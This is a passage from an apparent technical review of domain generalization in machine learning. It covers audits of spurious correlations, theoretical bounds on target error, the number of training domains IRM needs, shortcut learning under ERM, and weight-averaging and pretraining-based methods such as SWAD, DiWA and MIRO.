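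Salaudeen and colleagues compared the subsets OODSelect chose with random subsets and with the most frequently misclassified examples. The random subsets usually kept the positive correlation, as expected. The misclassified examples mostly had correlations near zero, which the researchers take as evidence that OODSelect isn't just finding difficult or mislabeled images. The fifth hospital of Camelyon17 is again an exception. Its 2,500 most frequently misclassified images had a rank correlation of −0.74, compared with +0.26 for the OODSelect subset of the same size.

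This comparison can't rule out wrong labels. If nearly every model fails on an image, the image can't separate good models from bad ones, so a correlation near zero is expected. The mislabeled images that matter are those where weak models sometimes match the wrong label by accident and strong models don't. Hospitals can also label the same finding differently, and the X-ray datasets have different annotation guidelines. A model that learned the training hospitals' conventions very well would then score lower at the new hospital, even without using any shortcut.

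The patients' records allow a partial check. Salaudeen and colleagues report that X-ray models with better overall performance did worse on patients with pleural conditions or an enlarged central chest cavity. Such a pattern is more useful to a hospital than an unexplained list of images. But one category of pleural conditions made up 68% of the selected X-rays and 61% of the full set, a modest difference for a subset that reverses the correlation. For the photographs, they asked language and vision models what the selected images had in common and got inconsistent answers.

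### Rare reversals or a blind spot

One reply to all of these audits is that if natural shifts seldom weaken a correlation enough to make it harmful, benchmarks that rarely contain harmful shifts represent practice fairly. A correlation that keeps helping at new hospitals is useful evidence, whatever its cause.

Salaudeen and colleagues argue that a bias can be present in both training and test data, raise average accuracy, and still harm the people it misdescribes. One of their examples is the association between occupation and gender. They are responding to the view that a correlation isn't spurious if it holds in aggregate. Their argument is a good reason to measure accuracy on subgroups. But protecting a known minority is a problem of subpopulation shift, and specialized methods already have a better record on those shifts when they have group labels.

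Even with a well-specified test, an invariance method can succeed only if the training domains reveal which correlations are unstable. In text classification experiments, *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) varied how much the strength of a spurious correlation differed between two training environments. When the strength was the same in both, IRM became equivalent to ERM. A small difference was often enough for IRM to start discarding the correlation, and its out-of-distribution accuracy tended to rise as the difference grew. A benchmark could therefore be an unfair test of IRM because of either its training set or its test set.

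The methods may also fail for reasons unrelated to the benchmarks. Galstyan and colleagues conclude from their error analysis that features that look the same across domains are neither necessary nor sufficient for generalization. In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) treat the conflict between causal theory and the benchmark results as only apparent and try to reconcile the two.

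A census of real deployments, chosen before anyone knows how well the models do, would help settle the dispute. For each deployment, researchers would train an ordinary model and one that can't use the suspected shortcut, for example by cropping out the background or hiding the chest tubes. The share of cases in which the restricted model does better would estimate how often natural shifts make relying on the shortcut harmful. None of the audits provides this number, because all of them start from datasets that researchers had already selected for other reasons.

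The other is a comparison like DomainBed on natural datasets that pass the audit, with training domains that differ in the suspect correlation and no use of test labels for tuning. If the specialized methods won there, the earlier ties would reflect the benchmarks more than the methods. The closest existing results are from Ye and colleagues, who found ERM competitive on CelebA and NICO. On present evidence, the objection explains why ERM is hard to beat on datasets such as PACS, but gives little reason to expect current methods to beat it on better ones.

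## Mathematical limits on generalizing to unseen domains

Better benchmarks might change which method performs best, but some failures would remain on any benchmark because the training data don't contain the information a learner needs to avoid them.

### Two worlds with the same training data

Suppose each photograph has two features, the animal's shape and the background, and each feature points to either "cow" or "camel". In every training domain, both features match the label. In the test domain, the two features always disagree with each other. This description fits both world A, where the label always matches the shape, and world B, where it always matches the background.

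| | Shape | Background | Label in world A | Label in world B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | cow | cow | cow | cow |
| Training | camel | camel | camel | camel |
| Test | cow | camel | cow | camel |
| Test | camel | cow | camel | cow |

An algorithm receives the same training data in both worlds, so it returns the same predictor. Any label it gives a test photograph is right in one world and wrong in the other. Its error rates in the two worlds therefore add up to 100%, so at least one is 50% or more. Predicting from shape gives error rates of 0% and 100%, and tossing a coin gives 50% in both. More training photographs wouldn't help unless some of them showed the two features in conflict.

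Training domains that differ from one another narrow down what the test domain could be like, but don't determine it. In Colored MNIST, the reliability of color varies between the training domains and the reliability of shape doesn't. This is consistent with a test domain where color misleads, as IRM assumes, but also with one where the handwriting is illegible and color is still right 90% of the time.

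*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a more general version of the argument. Two labeling rules give opposite labels in a region where the training distribution has no data and agree everywhere else. If 20% of test inputs fall in that region, a predictor's error rates under the two rules add up to at least 20%, so one of them is at least 10%. The argument therefore guarantees error only on the part of the test domain that the training data leave uncovered. The same work describes a recent response, *testable learning with distribution shift*, in which the learner also receives unlabeled target data and may reject them instead of returning a predictor.

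These arguments apply to ERM as much as to its competitors. If every labeling of the uncovered region were equally likely, every algorithm would average 50% accuracy there, the same as a coin toss (the *no-free-lunch* result). Real labelings are not equally likely. Anyone who knows about animals can label a cow on a beach, and pretraining gives a network some of the same information. An algorithm can succeed on a new domain only if its assumptions, wherever they come from, suit that domain.

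### A bound on the target error

What would be enough to assume? Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the bound that motivates DANN. For a two-class problem and any rule h in a class of rules H,

target error of h ≤ source error of h + D + λ

Here λ is the lowest sum of source error and target error that a single rule in H can reach. D is the largest difference, across all pairs of rules in H, between how often the two rules disagree in the source and how often they disagree in the target.

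To prove the bound, let g be the rule that reaches λ. The target error of h is at most the target error of g plus the rate at which h and g disagree in the target. That rate is at most D higher than their rate of disagreement in the source. Their disagreement in the source is at most the sum of their source errors. Adding these up gives the bound. The proof does not require the source and target to have the same labeling rule, though λ will be large if the rules differ a lot.

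In a Colored MNIST example of the bound, the source is the pooled training data, the target is the reversed domain, and H contains only the color rule, the shape rule and their opposites. Color and shape disagree on 32.5% of the source images and 70% of the target images, so D is 0.375. Shape is the best joint rule, with an error of 25% in each domain, so λ is 0.5.

| Rule | Source error | Bound on target error | Actual target error |
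|---|---|---|---|
| Color | 0.15 | 1.025 | 0.90 |
| Shape | 0.25 | 1.125 | 0.25 |

Both bounds are correct but useless, since no error rate can exceed 1. The worse rule has the lower bound because its source error is lower, and D and λ are the same for every rule in H. The rule with the lowest bound is therefore always the one with the lowest source error, which is the rule ERM is designed to find. Changing the features to reduce D, as DANN does, also changes H and can raise λ, which can't be measured without target labels.

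The bound is also loose in practice. Estimating D from samples adds a term that depends on the *VC dimension* of H, the largest number of points that rules in H can label in every possible way. With a VC dimension of only 10 and 100,000 unlabeled examples per domain, this term alone is about 0.20 at 95% confidence. In sentiment classification experiments by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, the distance between domains alone was sometimes well above 1/2, though the bound and the true error had similarly shaped curves.

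A version of the bound for several source domains compares the target domain with a weighted mixture of the sources. This version can be much tighter if some mixture resembles the target, but finding the right weights requires at least unlabeled target data.

### Which assumptions are enough

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) showed that even a cleverer algorithm would need both a small D and a small λ. The paper considered learners with labeled source data and unlabeled target data, and three assumptions: that the inputs in the two domains are similar (a small D), that one rule in H does well in both (a small λ), and *covariate shift*, which here means that any input has the same label probabilities in both domains.

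| Assumptions | Do they guarantee success? |
|---|---|
| Similar inputs and covariate shift | No, for any algorithm |
| A good joint rule and covariate shift | No, for any algorithm |
| Similar inputs and a good joint rule | Yes, even for ERM |

Similar inputs and covariate shift aren't enough, as an example with evenly spaced points on a line shows. The source contains only the odd-numbered points, all with label 0, and the target contains only the even-numbered ones. The even points all have label 0 in one world and label 1 in another. Covariate shift holds in both worlds because no point ever has two labels. If the points are close together, a simple rule such as a threshold can barely separate the two sets, so D is tiny. But the data available to the learner are the same in both worlds, so its error rates in the two again add up to 100%.

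The example is artificial, but photographs are like these points in that exactly the same image almost never occurs twice. Knowing that identical images have identical labels therefore helps little without a further assumption about similar images. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues make this point about large input spaces in general.

They also tested reweighting source examples to resemble the target. Suppose the source inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, with label 1 up to 0.7, label 0 from 0.7 to 0.9, and label 1 above 0.9. All the target inputs lie above 0.9. The learner must choose a threshold, predicting 1 below it and 0 above it. ERM chooses 0.7, which gets only the top tenth of the source wrong but predicts 0 for every target input. Reweighting keeps only the source examples above 0.9, so it predicts 1 for every target input. If the target labels are 1, reweighting makes no errors and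 ERM gets every target input wrong, and the reverse is true if they are 0. The learner has the same data in both cases, so the data can't show whether reweighting will help.

*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) observes that all the bounds it covers that have both a distance term and a joint-error term imply that even the most straightforward algorithm can learn. Any guarantee of success from these bounds therefore applies to ERM.

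Later work showed that unlabeled target data provably help in some settings. Ben-David and Urner proved in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that the total number of examples a learner needs can grow without limit as the input space grows, even under very strong assumptions. In those settings, however, most of the examples can be unlabeled data from the target, and the number of labeled examples stays at its usual level.

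### How many domains IRM needs

IRM is supposed to replace assumptions about the target with evidence from several training domains. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) worked out how many domains this takes. In their model, the label y is +1 or −1. The invariant features are Gaussian with mean yμ and the spurious features are Gaussian with mean yν, where μ is the same in every domain and ν changes between domains. The input is some function of these features that loses no information, and the learner has unlimited data from each training domain.

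Suppose first that the function is linear and that there are one invariant feature, with mean 1, and two spurious features. All three have a standard deviation of 1. The table gives the means of the spurious features for examples labeled +1.

| | Training domain 1 | Training domain 2 | New domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of spurious feature 1 | 2 | 1 | −2 |
| Mean of spurious feature 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
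| Mean of their sum | 3 | 3 | −3 |
| Accuracy from the invariant feature | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| Accuracy from the invariant feature and the sum | 99% | 99% | 7% |

Each spurious feature varies between the training domains, but their sum doesn't. The best weight on the sum is the same in both domains, so a predictor that uses that weight satisfies IRM's constraint. It also has a lower training error than the invariant predictor, so IRM selects it. In a new domain where the correlations reverse, this predictor is right only 7% of the time.

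A third training domain with spurious means of 2 and 0 would show that the sum is not stable, because its mean in that domain would be 2. In general, each domain rules out one way of combining spurious features that looks stable. Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that, apart from degenerate cases, the best solution to the IRM problem is the optimal invariant predictor if and only if there are more training domains than spurious features. With 10 invariant and 100 spurious features, this requires at least 101 domains. The guarantee in the original IRM paper would have required about 111 and did not cover smaller numbers.

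With too few domains, IRM may not use the invariant features at all. In the example, a predictor that uses only the sum of the spurious features is right 98% of the time in training and satisfies the constraint. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that such purely spurious predictors exist whenever there are no more domains than spurious features, and that they beat the invariant predictor in any training domain where the correlation is strong enough. DomainBed's datasets provide two to five training domains, and a photograph surely has more than five spurious features, though the exact number is unknown.

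For nonlinear models, the number of training domains no longer determines whether IRM works. The spurious features of the training examples cluster around the means of their domains. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only the invariant features when an example falls inside a cluster and switches to ERM's solution otherwise. With 1,000 spurious features and clusters that extend about 22% farther than an example's typical distance from its mean, fewer than one training example in ten trillion falls outside. The predictor therefore looks almost perfectly invariant on the training data, and the IRM penalty is practically zero. But if a new domain's mean is far enough from all the training means, nearly all its examples fall outside the clusters, and the predictor behaves like ERM. With these numbers, a shift of one standard deviation in every spurious feature would be enough,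 though the theorem as stated requires a larger one. If the correlations also reverse strongly enough, the error rate is about 97.5% or higher.

The same constructions also make V-REx and similar methods fail. Training domains that cover the space of possible domains would prevent this failure, but then ERM would probably do just as well.

I find the linear result more telling than the nonlinear one, 

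because it describes the best solution to the IRM problem. The nonlinear theorem shows only that a bad predictor exists and that the training objective can hardly distinguish it from a good one. Whether gradient descent would ever find such an odd predictor is a separate matter, which the theorem leaves open.

### Why ERM uses shortcuts in easy problems

To find out why ERM uses spurious features even when they add no information, Nagarajan and colleagues studied problems that are as easy as possible. In these problems, the invariant features determine the label exactly and have the same distribution in every domain. The spurious feature takes only two values, is independent of the invariant features within each class, and is a separate input.

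In the simplest such problem, the invariant feature equals the label y, and the spurious feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. The data consist of four points at the corners of a square. The linear classifier with the widest margin ignores the spurious feature, however strongly it correlates with the label, so ERM should succeed, but Nagarajan and colleagues found two reasons why it often doesn't.

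One reason is geometric. In real data, separating more examples takes larger weights, probably because a larger sample contains more unusual examples. Let r be the size of the weights needed to separate only the minority, such as cows on sand and camels on grass, divided by the size needed to separate everything, using invariant features in both cases. If the minority is small, r is small. It is then cheaper to let the spurious feature handle the majority and use the invariant features for the exceptions. For a spurious feature with values +1 and −1, the widest-margin classifier gives it a weight w that satisfies

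1 − 2√r ≤ w ≤ 1/r − 1

If r is 0.04, the weight is at least 0.6. Flipping the spurious feature then lowers an example's score by at least 1.2, which is more than the margin of 1, so the examples closest to the boundary are misclassified. If r is 0.9, the weight is at most 0.11, so a flip lowers the score by at most 0.22.

The other reason is statistical, and it affects even the four-point problem. Early in training, every example has about the same influence, so gradient descent increases the spurious weight in proportion to 2p − 1. With an exponential loss, this weight settles at ½ ln(p/(1 − p)), or about 1.1 when p is 90%. The invariant weight keeps growing, but only roughly as the logarithm of training time. The spurious feature's relative influence therefore only halves between the thousandth step and the millionth.

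To isolate this effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of each image, one in which a spurious feature matched the label and one in which it didn't. They then duplicated the matching copies until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplication doesn't change the geometry of the data, but networks trained on the unbalanced set were more vulnerable to changes in the spurious feature.

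A model can learn a shortcut even when the feature it relies on has no visible correlation with the label. In another experiment, most of the training photographs of cats and dogs had a bluish tint and a few had a greenish one, with no link between tint and animal. Accuracy fell by at least 20 points when every test photograph was greenish.

Of the two simple ways to balance groups, reweighting counteracts only the statistical effect, while subsampling reduces both.

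### Bounds on the number of domains

Perhaps the domain generalization methods would do better with more domains. Wang, Wu and Zhang, in *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains*, attribute the results in DomainBed to this shortage. They consider m inputs whose labels can differ from one domain to the next, and a learner that knows everything about each of its E training domains. For any algorithm, there are cases where the average error exceeds the lowest possible by at least

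c · min( (m − 1)/(Eh), √((m − 1)/E) )

where c is a constant and h, between 0 and 1, measures how consistently the domains agree on a label.

The same square root appears in the margin of error of an opinion poll. Suppose 51% of domains give an input the label 1 and 49% give it the label 0. Each training domain is like one respondent, however much data it contains. With 2,500 domains, the standard error of the observed share is one percentage point, so the majority label among even that many domains would often be wrong. In the hardest cases, halving the excess error takes four times as many domains.

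This bound probably doesn't explain the DomainBed results. It applies only when there are at least as many domains as the VC dimension of the class of classifiers, and for a large neural network that dimension is far larger than the number of domains in any benchmark. Wang and colleagues suggest that the true limit may be even higher with fewer domains, but they don't prove it. The bound's hard cases also involve the same input having different labels in different domains, which is rare in pictures of horses and guitars. Because c is unspecified, the bound doesn't give a required number of domains for any dataset.

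Their experiment is more informative. They trained nine algorithms with default settings on versions of Colored MNIST with up to 192 training domains. For each domain, they randomly chose how strongly color was linked to the label, from perfect agreement to perfect disagreement. In the test domain, color carried no information about the label. The table shows test accuracy for five of the algorithms, with models chosen by training-domain validation.

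| Training domains | ERM | IRM | GroupDRO | MLDG | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 67.0 | 55.0 | 67.1 | 67.4 | 65.9 |
| 10 | 72.3 | 66.9 | 72.2 | 72.7 | 72.3 |
| 30 | 73.3 | 71.1 | 73.3 | 73.9 | 73.3 |
| 192 | 74.4 | 72.9 | 74.4 | 74.6 | 74.4 |

Adding domains raised accuracy toward 75%, the most that shape allows. But it helped ERM as much as most of the other methods, and IRM was less accurate than ERM at every number of domains. A simple explanation is that across many random domains, color agrees with the label about half the time, so it stops being useful in the pooled data and ERM learns shape. With only four domains, the average agreement can easily be 35% or 65%, so color still helps predict the label. Each new domain also added training examples, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of more varied data from the effect of more data.

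*How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (Dwork, Hu and Shao, 2025) proves a more optimistic result for a less demanding goal. It assumes that domains are random draws from some population and that at least one rule has a tolerable error, say 30%, in all of them. The goal is to find a rule whose error stays below a slightly higher threshold in nearly every new domain.

ERM can fail at this even with unlimited data. Suppose there are only two rules. One errs 30% of the time in every domain. The other makes no errors in half the domains and errs 50% of the time in the rest. ERM chooses the second rule because its average error is 25%, although it is no better than guessing in half of all domains. Minimizing the largest error across the training domains leads to the first rule if the training set includes at least one domain where the second rule errs, which has a 97% chance of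 happening with five training domains.

How many domains this approach needs depends on what Dwork and colleagues call the *domain shattering dimension*. Take a set of domains and divide it into two parts in any way. If, for every such division, some rule does well on all the domains in one part and badly on all those in the other, the rules *shatter* the set. The dimension d is the size of the largest set they can shatter, where doing badly means an error above the threshold and doing well means an error below it by a margin α. With n training domains, the share of new domains in which the chosen rule fails is at most on the order of

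(d log² n + log(1/δ)) / n

with probability 1 − δ. For fixed d, doubling the number of domains roughly halves the failures. In the example with two rules, d is 1. It is also 1 whenever all the domains are sufficiently similar, and it is never more than about log(1/α) times the VC dimension. A nearly matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can do much better in general, though its proof sometimes has to add a few domains to the family.

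Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that d is usually hard to compute, so a hospital network can't yet use the theorem to decide how many hospitals to include. The theorem also assumes that the new hospital comes from the same population as the training hospitals. Nagarajan and colleagues point out that this assumption has little practical meaning when there are three or four training domains.

### Why worst cases don't explain ties

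The worst-case theorems show that every algorithm fails on some domain. They don't support the conclusion that specialized methods tie with ERM because the problem is impossible. ERM classifies 85.5% of PACS images correctly, so PACS is not a domain on which it fails. A limit that applies to every algorithm also doesn't imply that all algorithms will have the same accuracy on an ordinary dataset. In the two-worlds example, one algorithm can have an error of 0% and another 100% in world A, so a benchmark drawn from that world would clearly rank one above the other.

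The result on IRM comes closest to an explanation, since it implies that IRM will use spurious features when there are few domains. But Colored MNIST has two training domains and essentially one spurious feature, so by this result IRM has enough domains. IRM did learn to avoid color with a suitable penalty, and it failed in DomainBed mainly because other models had better validation scores. A shortage of domains can't fully explain the results on real data either. The molecule dataset in WILDS has 120,084 domains, and ERM still beat CORAL, IRM and GroupDRO on it by wide margins.

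The example by Dwork and colleagues suggests instead that the benchmarks may measure the wrong thing. GroupDRO, with domains as groups, minimizes the largest error across training domains, and it scored below ERM in DomainBed. But DomainBed averages accuracy over the test domains. By that measure, the rule that fails in half the domains scores 75% and the reliable one scores 70%, so ERM would win even though Dwork and colleagues designed the example to show its failure.

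## Settings where specialized methods beat standard training

A specialized method can beat ERM by optimizing for a different goal. Dwork and colleagues showed this in theory for minimizing the worst error in any domain. Some methods have also beaten ERM on average accuracy in experiments, usually because they used information or assumptions that ERM did not.

### Averaging the weights of many models

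*SWAD* (Cha, Chun and colleagues, 2021) keeps ERM's objective but averages the network's weights over every step in a stretch of training, instead of keeping a single checkpoint. The stretch begins when the loss on held-out training-domain data stops falling, and ends when that loss has risen 20% or 30% above its level at the start of the stretch.

SWAD averaged 66.9% accuracy on the five DomainBed datasets that aren't digits. Cha and colleagues reported a gain of 3.6 points over ERM, but they compared SWAD with DomainBed's original ERM result and trained three times as long on DomainNet. Their own ERM runs, with the longer training, averaged 64.2%, so SWAD's gain is closer to 2.7 points.

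Domain labels contribute almost nothing to SWAD's gains. SWAD uses them only to put equal numbers of images from each domain in a batch. On ImageNet, which has no domains, it still raised accuracy on artistic renditions from 36.7% to 38.8%. Adding CORAL, which uses domain labels, raised SWAD's average accuracy on DomainBed by only 0.4 points.

Cha and colleagues explain the gain by *flat minima*, regions where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. They prove that the target loss is at most the worst training loss near the chosen weights, plus a measure of the distance between domains and a term for sample size. Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, object that flatness does nothing to reduce the distance between domains. They start instead from the fact that averaging the weights of similar networks is nearly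 the same as averaging their predictions. With squared error, the expected error of an average of M models is then roughly

bias² + variance/M + (1 − 1/M) · covariance

Bias is the error that remains in the average prediction over all possible training runs. Variance measures how much predictions differ from run to run, and covariance measures how much two models' predictions deviate in the same direction. If 20 models are averaged and the variance is 1, the variance and covariance terms add up to about 0.91 when the covariance is 0.9, but only about 0.53 when it is 0.5. Averaging therefore helps more when the models make different mistakes.

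Checkpoints from one run make similar mistakes, so Ramé and colleagues' method, DiWA, averages networks from separate runs. It trains 20 networks by ERM from the same pretrained weights, with different hyperparameters and random choices, then averages their weights. An ordinary hyperparameter search would train the same 20 networks but keep only one. The runs can't differ too much, because averaging very different networks may give a worse network than any of them.

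| Average accuracy | Random final layer | Final layer trained first |
|---|---|---|
| ERM, best of 20 runs | 64.6 | 65.6 |
| Weights averaged within one run | 66.6 | 67.1 |
| DiWA, 20 runs | 66.8 | 67.6 |
| DiWA, 60 runs | 67.1 | 68.0 |

DiWA's best result, which averages the weights from 60 training runs, is 2.4 points above standard training (ERM) with the same starting weights. Averaging weights within a single run accounts for 1.5 of those points, and the other 59 runs add 0.9.

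Weight averaging can't correct a mistake that all the models share, such as relying on color in Colored MNIST. Ramé and colleagues found that averaging fails there, as their analysis predicts. They connect bias to correlation shift and variance to diversity shift, the main kind in DomainBed's realistic datasets. DiWA therefore relies on the learned correlations not reversing in the new domain, though the inputs there may look unfamiliar.

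Domain information can still add a little accuracy. On OfficeHome's art images, ERM scored 62.9% without averaging, and averaging 20 ERM runs raised this to 67.3%. Replacing some of those runs with Mixup and CORAL runs raised it to 68.4%. Ramé and colleagues attribute the extra 1.1 points to greater diversity among the models.

### Staying close to a pretrained model

Junbum Cha also led the work on MIRO, which uses the pretrained network as a source of information about unseen domains. In *Domain Generalization by Mutual-Information Regularization with Pre-trained Models*, Cha, Lee and colleagues (2022) start with an imaginary "oracle" network that works in every possible domain. They want a model to keep its features informative about the oracle's features while it learns the task. Because no such oracle exists, they use the pretrained network instead.

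In practice, MIRO keeps a frozen copy of the pretrained network and adds a penalty to the ERM loss. For a single feature, the penalty is

λ · average of [ log v + (z − z₀)²/v ]

where z is the feature's current value for an image, z₀ is its value in the frozen copy, and v is a positive number that the method learns for that feature. The best v equals the average squared change in the feature, D, which makes the penalty λ(log D + 1). Doubling D then costs the same whether it starts at 0.01 or at 1. A feature that has barely moved stays under tight control, while one that must change for the new task can do so at a moderate cost.

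MIRO's gain depends heavily on the pretrained network. Cha and colleagues tuned λ on the training domains.

| Pretrained network | ERM | MIRO |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 1.3 million ImageNet images | 64.2 | 65.9 |
| RegNet, 3.6 billion Instagram images | 68.0 | 74.1 |
| CLIP transformer, 400 million captioned images | 61.1 | 73.7 |

MIRO's 12.6-point gain with CLIP is large partly because ordinary fine-tuning harmed CLIP, leaving it less accurate than the much smaller ImageNet model. In later tests by Teterwak and colleagues, MIRO was only a few points more accurate than CLIP without any fine-tuning.

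Preserving pretrained features does not by itself reliably beat ERM. Cha and colleagues tested six methods other than MIRO that use the pretrained model during training. With a network pretrained on ImageNet, only one beat ERM, by 0.3 points. On Camelyon17, whose tissue images look very different from ImageNet photographs, MIRO raised average accuracy across five hospitals from 94.9% to 95.6%.

SWAD, DiWA and MIRO are designed to work in unseen domains, and they do better than CORAL on DomainBed. If they count as domain generalization methods, then some domain generalization methods clearly beat ERM. But none of them compares the training domains to find out what stays the same, which was the original reason for expecting such methods to win. SWAD and DiWA are better described as improved ways to run ERM, and ERM++ adopted weight averaging for that purpose. MIRO changes the objective, but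 the extra information it uses comes from pretraining, not from domain labels.

### When annotators disagree about the same sentence

The discussion so far assumes that one predictor can suit every domain. This fails under *posterior drift*, where the best label for the same input differs between domains. For example, when five annotators rated the sentence "Old people's appearance contains so much lived life," two called it very positive, two somewhat positive and one very negative. If each annotator is a domain, a model that sees only the sentence can agree with at most two of the five, however much training data it has.

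Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization*, compare two kinds of ERM for such problems. Pooled ERM learns a predictor f(x) that uses only the input. *Domain-informed ERM* learns f(x, m), where m describes the domain, such as the annotator's age. It minimizes the same average loss but needs m at test time as well as in training.

How much can the description help? Let the *margin* be the difference between the probabilities of the two most likely labels, given x and m. For the best possible predictor of each kind, Zhu and colleagues prove that

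average of (margin × disagreement) ≤ reduction in error ≤ average disagreement

where disagreement is 1 if the two predictors choose different labels and 0 if they choose the same one.

Suppose 60% of annotators are young and label a certain sentence positive 90% of the time, while the other 40% are old and label it positive 20% of the time. The pooled chance of a positive label is 62%, so the best pooled predictor predicts "positive" and is wrong 38% of the time. A predictor that also uses the annotator's age predicts "negative" for the old annotators and is wrong only 14% of the time. The two predictors disagree for 40% of annotators, where the margin is 0.6, so the bound puts the reduction in error between 24 and 40 percentage points, and the actual reduction is 24.

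A simpler lower bound on the reduction is γε/2, which holds if the margin is always at least γ and two randomly drawn descriptions imply different best labels for the same input with probability at least ε. In the example, γ is 0.6 and ε is 0.48, so the reduction is at least 14.4 points.

Training on pooled data from all domains is enough when each input has the same best label in every domain, even if the label probabilities differ. For example, if older annotators called a sentence positive 60% of the time and younger annotators also usually called it positive, "positive" would be the best answer for both groups, and knowing an annotator's age wouldn't help. Most image benchmarks, including PACS, come close to meeting this condition.

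A description of the domain can still help a model that is too simple. Suppose the inputs in one domain lie between 0 and 2, with the class boundary at 1, and the inputs in another lie between 4 and 6, with the boundary at 5. A linear rule with a single threshold can't handle both domains unless the domain is an extra input. A more flexible model could learn both boundaries from the original input alone.

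Zhu and colleagues tested these predictions on text and images.

| Test | Description of the domain | Pooled ERM | Domain-informed ERM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, by annotator | Personal profile | 49.1 | 90.5 |
| Amazon star ratings, by reviewer | 20 other reviews, without ratings | 72.2 | 73.4 |
| PACS, smaller CLIP model | Name of the style | 95.0 | 95.4 |
| PACS, larger CLIP model | Name of the style | 98.6 | 98.6 |

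On the sentiment task, IRM, GroupDRO and CORAL scored between 48.1% and 49.1%. Training used the identity of the annotator who supplied each label, but the models predicted from the sentence alone, so they could not use that information at test time.

The 41-point gain is probably a poor guide to results with new annotators. Zhu and colleagues say that the Amazon test reviewers are absent from training, but they don't say this about the 878 test annotators. The profiles contain 12 details, including age, income, region and politics, which together could often identify a person. If many of the same people labeled the training sentences, the model could have learned their individual habits.

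Another of their experiments fits this suspicion. With a frozen language model, adding the profile improved a linear classifier by less than one point and a small neural network by 23 to 30 points. A linear classifier can learn that older people give higher ratings, but only the neural network can recognize a particular combination of details. However, the neural network could also learn real interactions between a sentence and a type of reader.

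The Amazon result is a cleaner test of generalization because all 1,334 test reviewers are new. The gain is 1.2 points on average and 1.3 points for the reviewer at the 10th percentile, both about as large as the variation between ERM runs. A reviewer's writing style seems to reveal only a little about how generously they rate products.

On PACS, larger image models usually gained less, which the theory predicts if larger models are more flexible. One exception was the DINOv3 family, where the medium-sized model gained 2.7 points and the smallest gained 1.6.

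Tabular data may be the best place to look for larger gains. Liu and colleagues found that the relation between inputs and label often changes across tabular domains, and facts that describe the domain, such as a person's state of residence, are often easy to record. These facts must mean the same thing in a new domain as in the training domains. For example, a model trained without data from a state can't learn much from that state's name.

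### A predicted advantage under label noise

Wrong labels could also give specialized methods an advantage. Qiao and Low (2024) studied this possibility in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, using linear classifiers with enough irrelevant features to memorize every exception.

Suppose a training set has 1,000 examples in which a spurious feature matches the true label 95% of the time and an invariant feature always does. With clean labels, a classifier that uses the invariant feature has nothing to memorize, while one that uses the spurious feature has to memorize 50 exceptions. If a quarter of the labels are flipped at random, the first classifier has to memorize 250 examples and the second 275, so the disadvantage of using the spurious feature falls from 50 examples to 25.

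In general, relying on the shortcut requires memorizing n(1 − γ)(1 − 2η) more examples than relying on the invariant feature, where n is the number of examples, γ is how often the spurious feature matches the true label, and η is the share of flipped labels. Each memorized example adds to the size of the weights, and gradient descent tends to find solutions with small weights. If the spurious feature needs smaller weights than the invariant one, enough label noise can reduce the extra memorization until the shortcut has the smaller weights overall.

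IRM and V-REx resist memorization. With a strong penalty, IRM reverses the gradient on an example once the model becomes too confident about it. V-REx does something similar to whole domains. It multiplies the gradient from domain e by a number proportional to

1 + 2λ(Rₑ − average risk)

where λ is the weight of its penalty. When λ is 100, this number becomes negative once a domain's risk is more than 0.005 below the average, and training then pushes that risk back up. ERM and Mixup have no such brake.

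The Colored MNIST results confirmed the prediction. With almost no label noise, ERM was competitive because shape then predicts the label better than color does. As noise rose toward the usual 25%, IRM and V-REx clearly outperformed ERM. GroupDRO performed better than ERM but worse than the other two, and it memorized the wrong labels when trained four times as long.

The same advantage did not appear on real images. Qiao and Low added label noise to Waterbirds, CelebA and four DomainBed datasets. They also made versions of Waterbirds and CelebA with two training domains that contain different shares of the minority groups. In the 12 resulting comparisons under label noise, IRM's average was always lower than ERM's. V-REx's average was lower than ERM's in eight, tied in one and higher in three.

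Two of V-REx's three wins over standard training were on the modified datasets, by 2.0 points on Waterbirds and 4.5 on CelebA. Both datasets contain a spurious correlation whose strength varies between domains, which V-REx needs in order to work, so the wins may not be due to chance. But on CelebA each average has a standard error of about 2 points, and IRM, which should benefit for the same reason, did worse than standard training on both datasets.

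Mixup was the best method on the four DomainBed datasets, beating ERM in seven of eight comparisons and tying in the other. According to the theory, Mixup is one of the methods that don't protect against noise, so resistance to memorization can't have been the main factor on these datasets.

Qiao and Low suggest several reasons for the gap between theory and practice. Pretrained networks need less training, so they have less time to memorize. The spurious feature may be harder to learn than the invariant one; for example, gender may be harder to recognize than blond hair. In the modified datasets, the strength of the spurious correlation differed by less than two points between the training domains, which leaves little variation for an invariance penalty to act on. Qiao and Low also chose models using data from the test distribution, so even the success on Colored MNIST depended on information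 a user would not have.

### Recent tests tuned on the training domains

Two comparisons from autumn 2026 chose their models without target data, and neither found a specialized objective that reliably beats ERM. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) tested several objectives on data from phones' motion sensors. None was significantly better than ERM in either of the two settings, and several were significantly worse in one. ERM++ came closest. It gained 0.8 points on average, including 2.3 with one network and 2.0 with another, but only 53% of its runs beat plain ERM.

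*A Controlled Evaluation of Curvature Inspired Scalar Feature Scaling for Domain Generalization* (2026) tested a method that learns a separate scale for the features of each training domain. Across 384 runs, the separate scales had no practical advantage over one shared scale. The full method scored 1.6 points below standard training (ERM), but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

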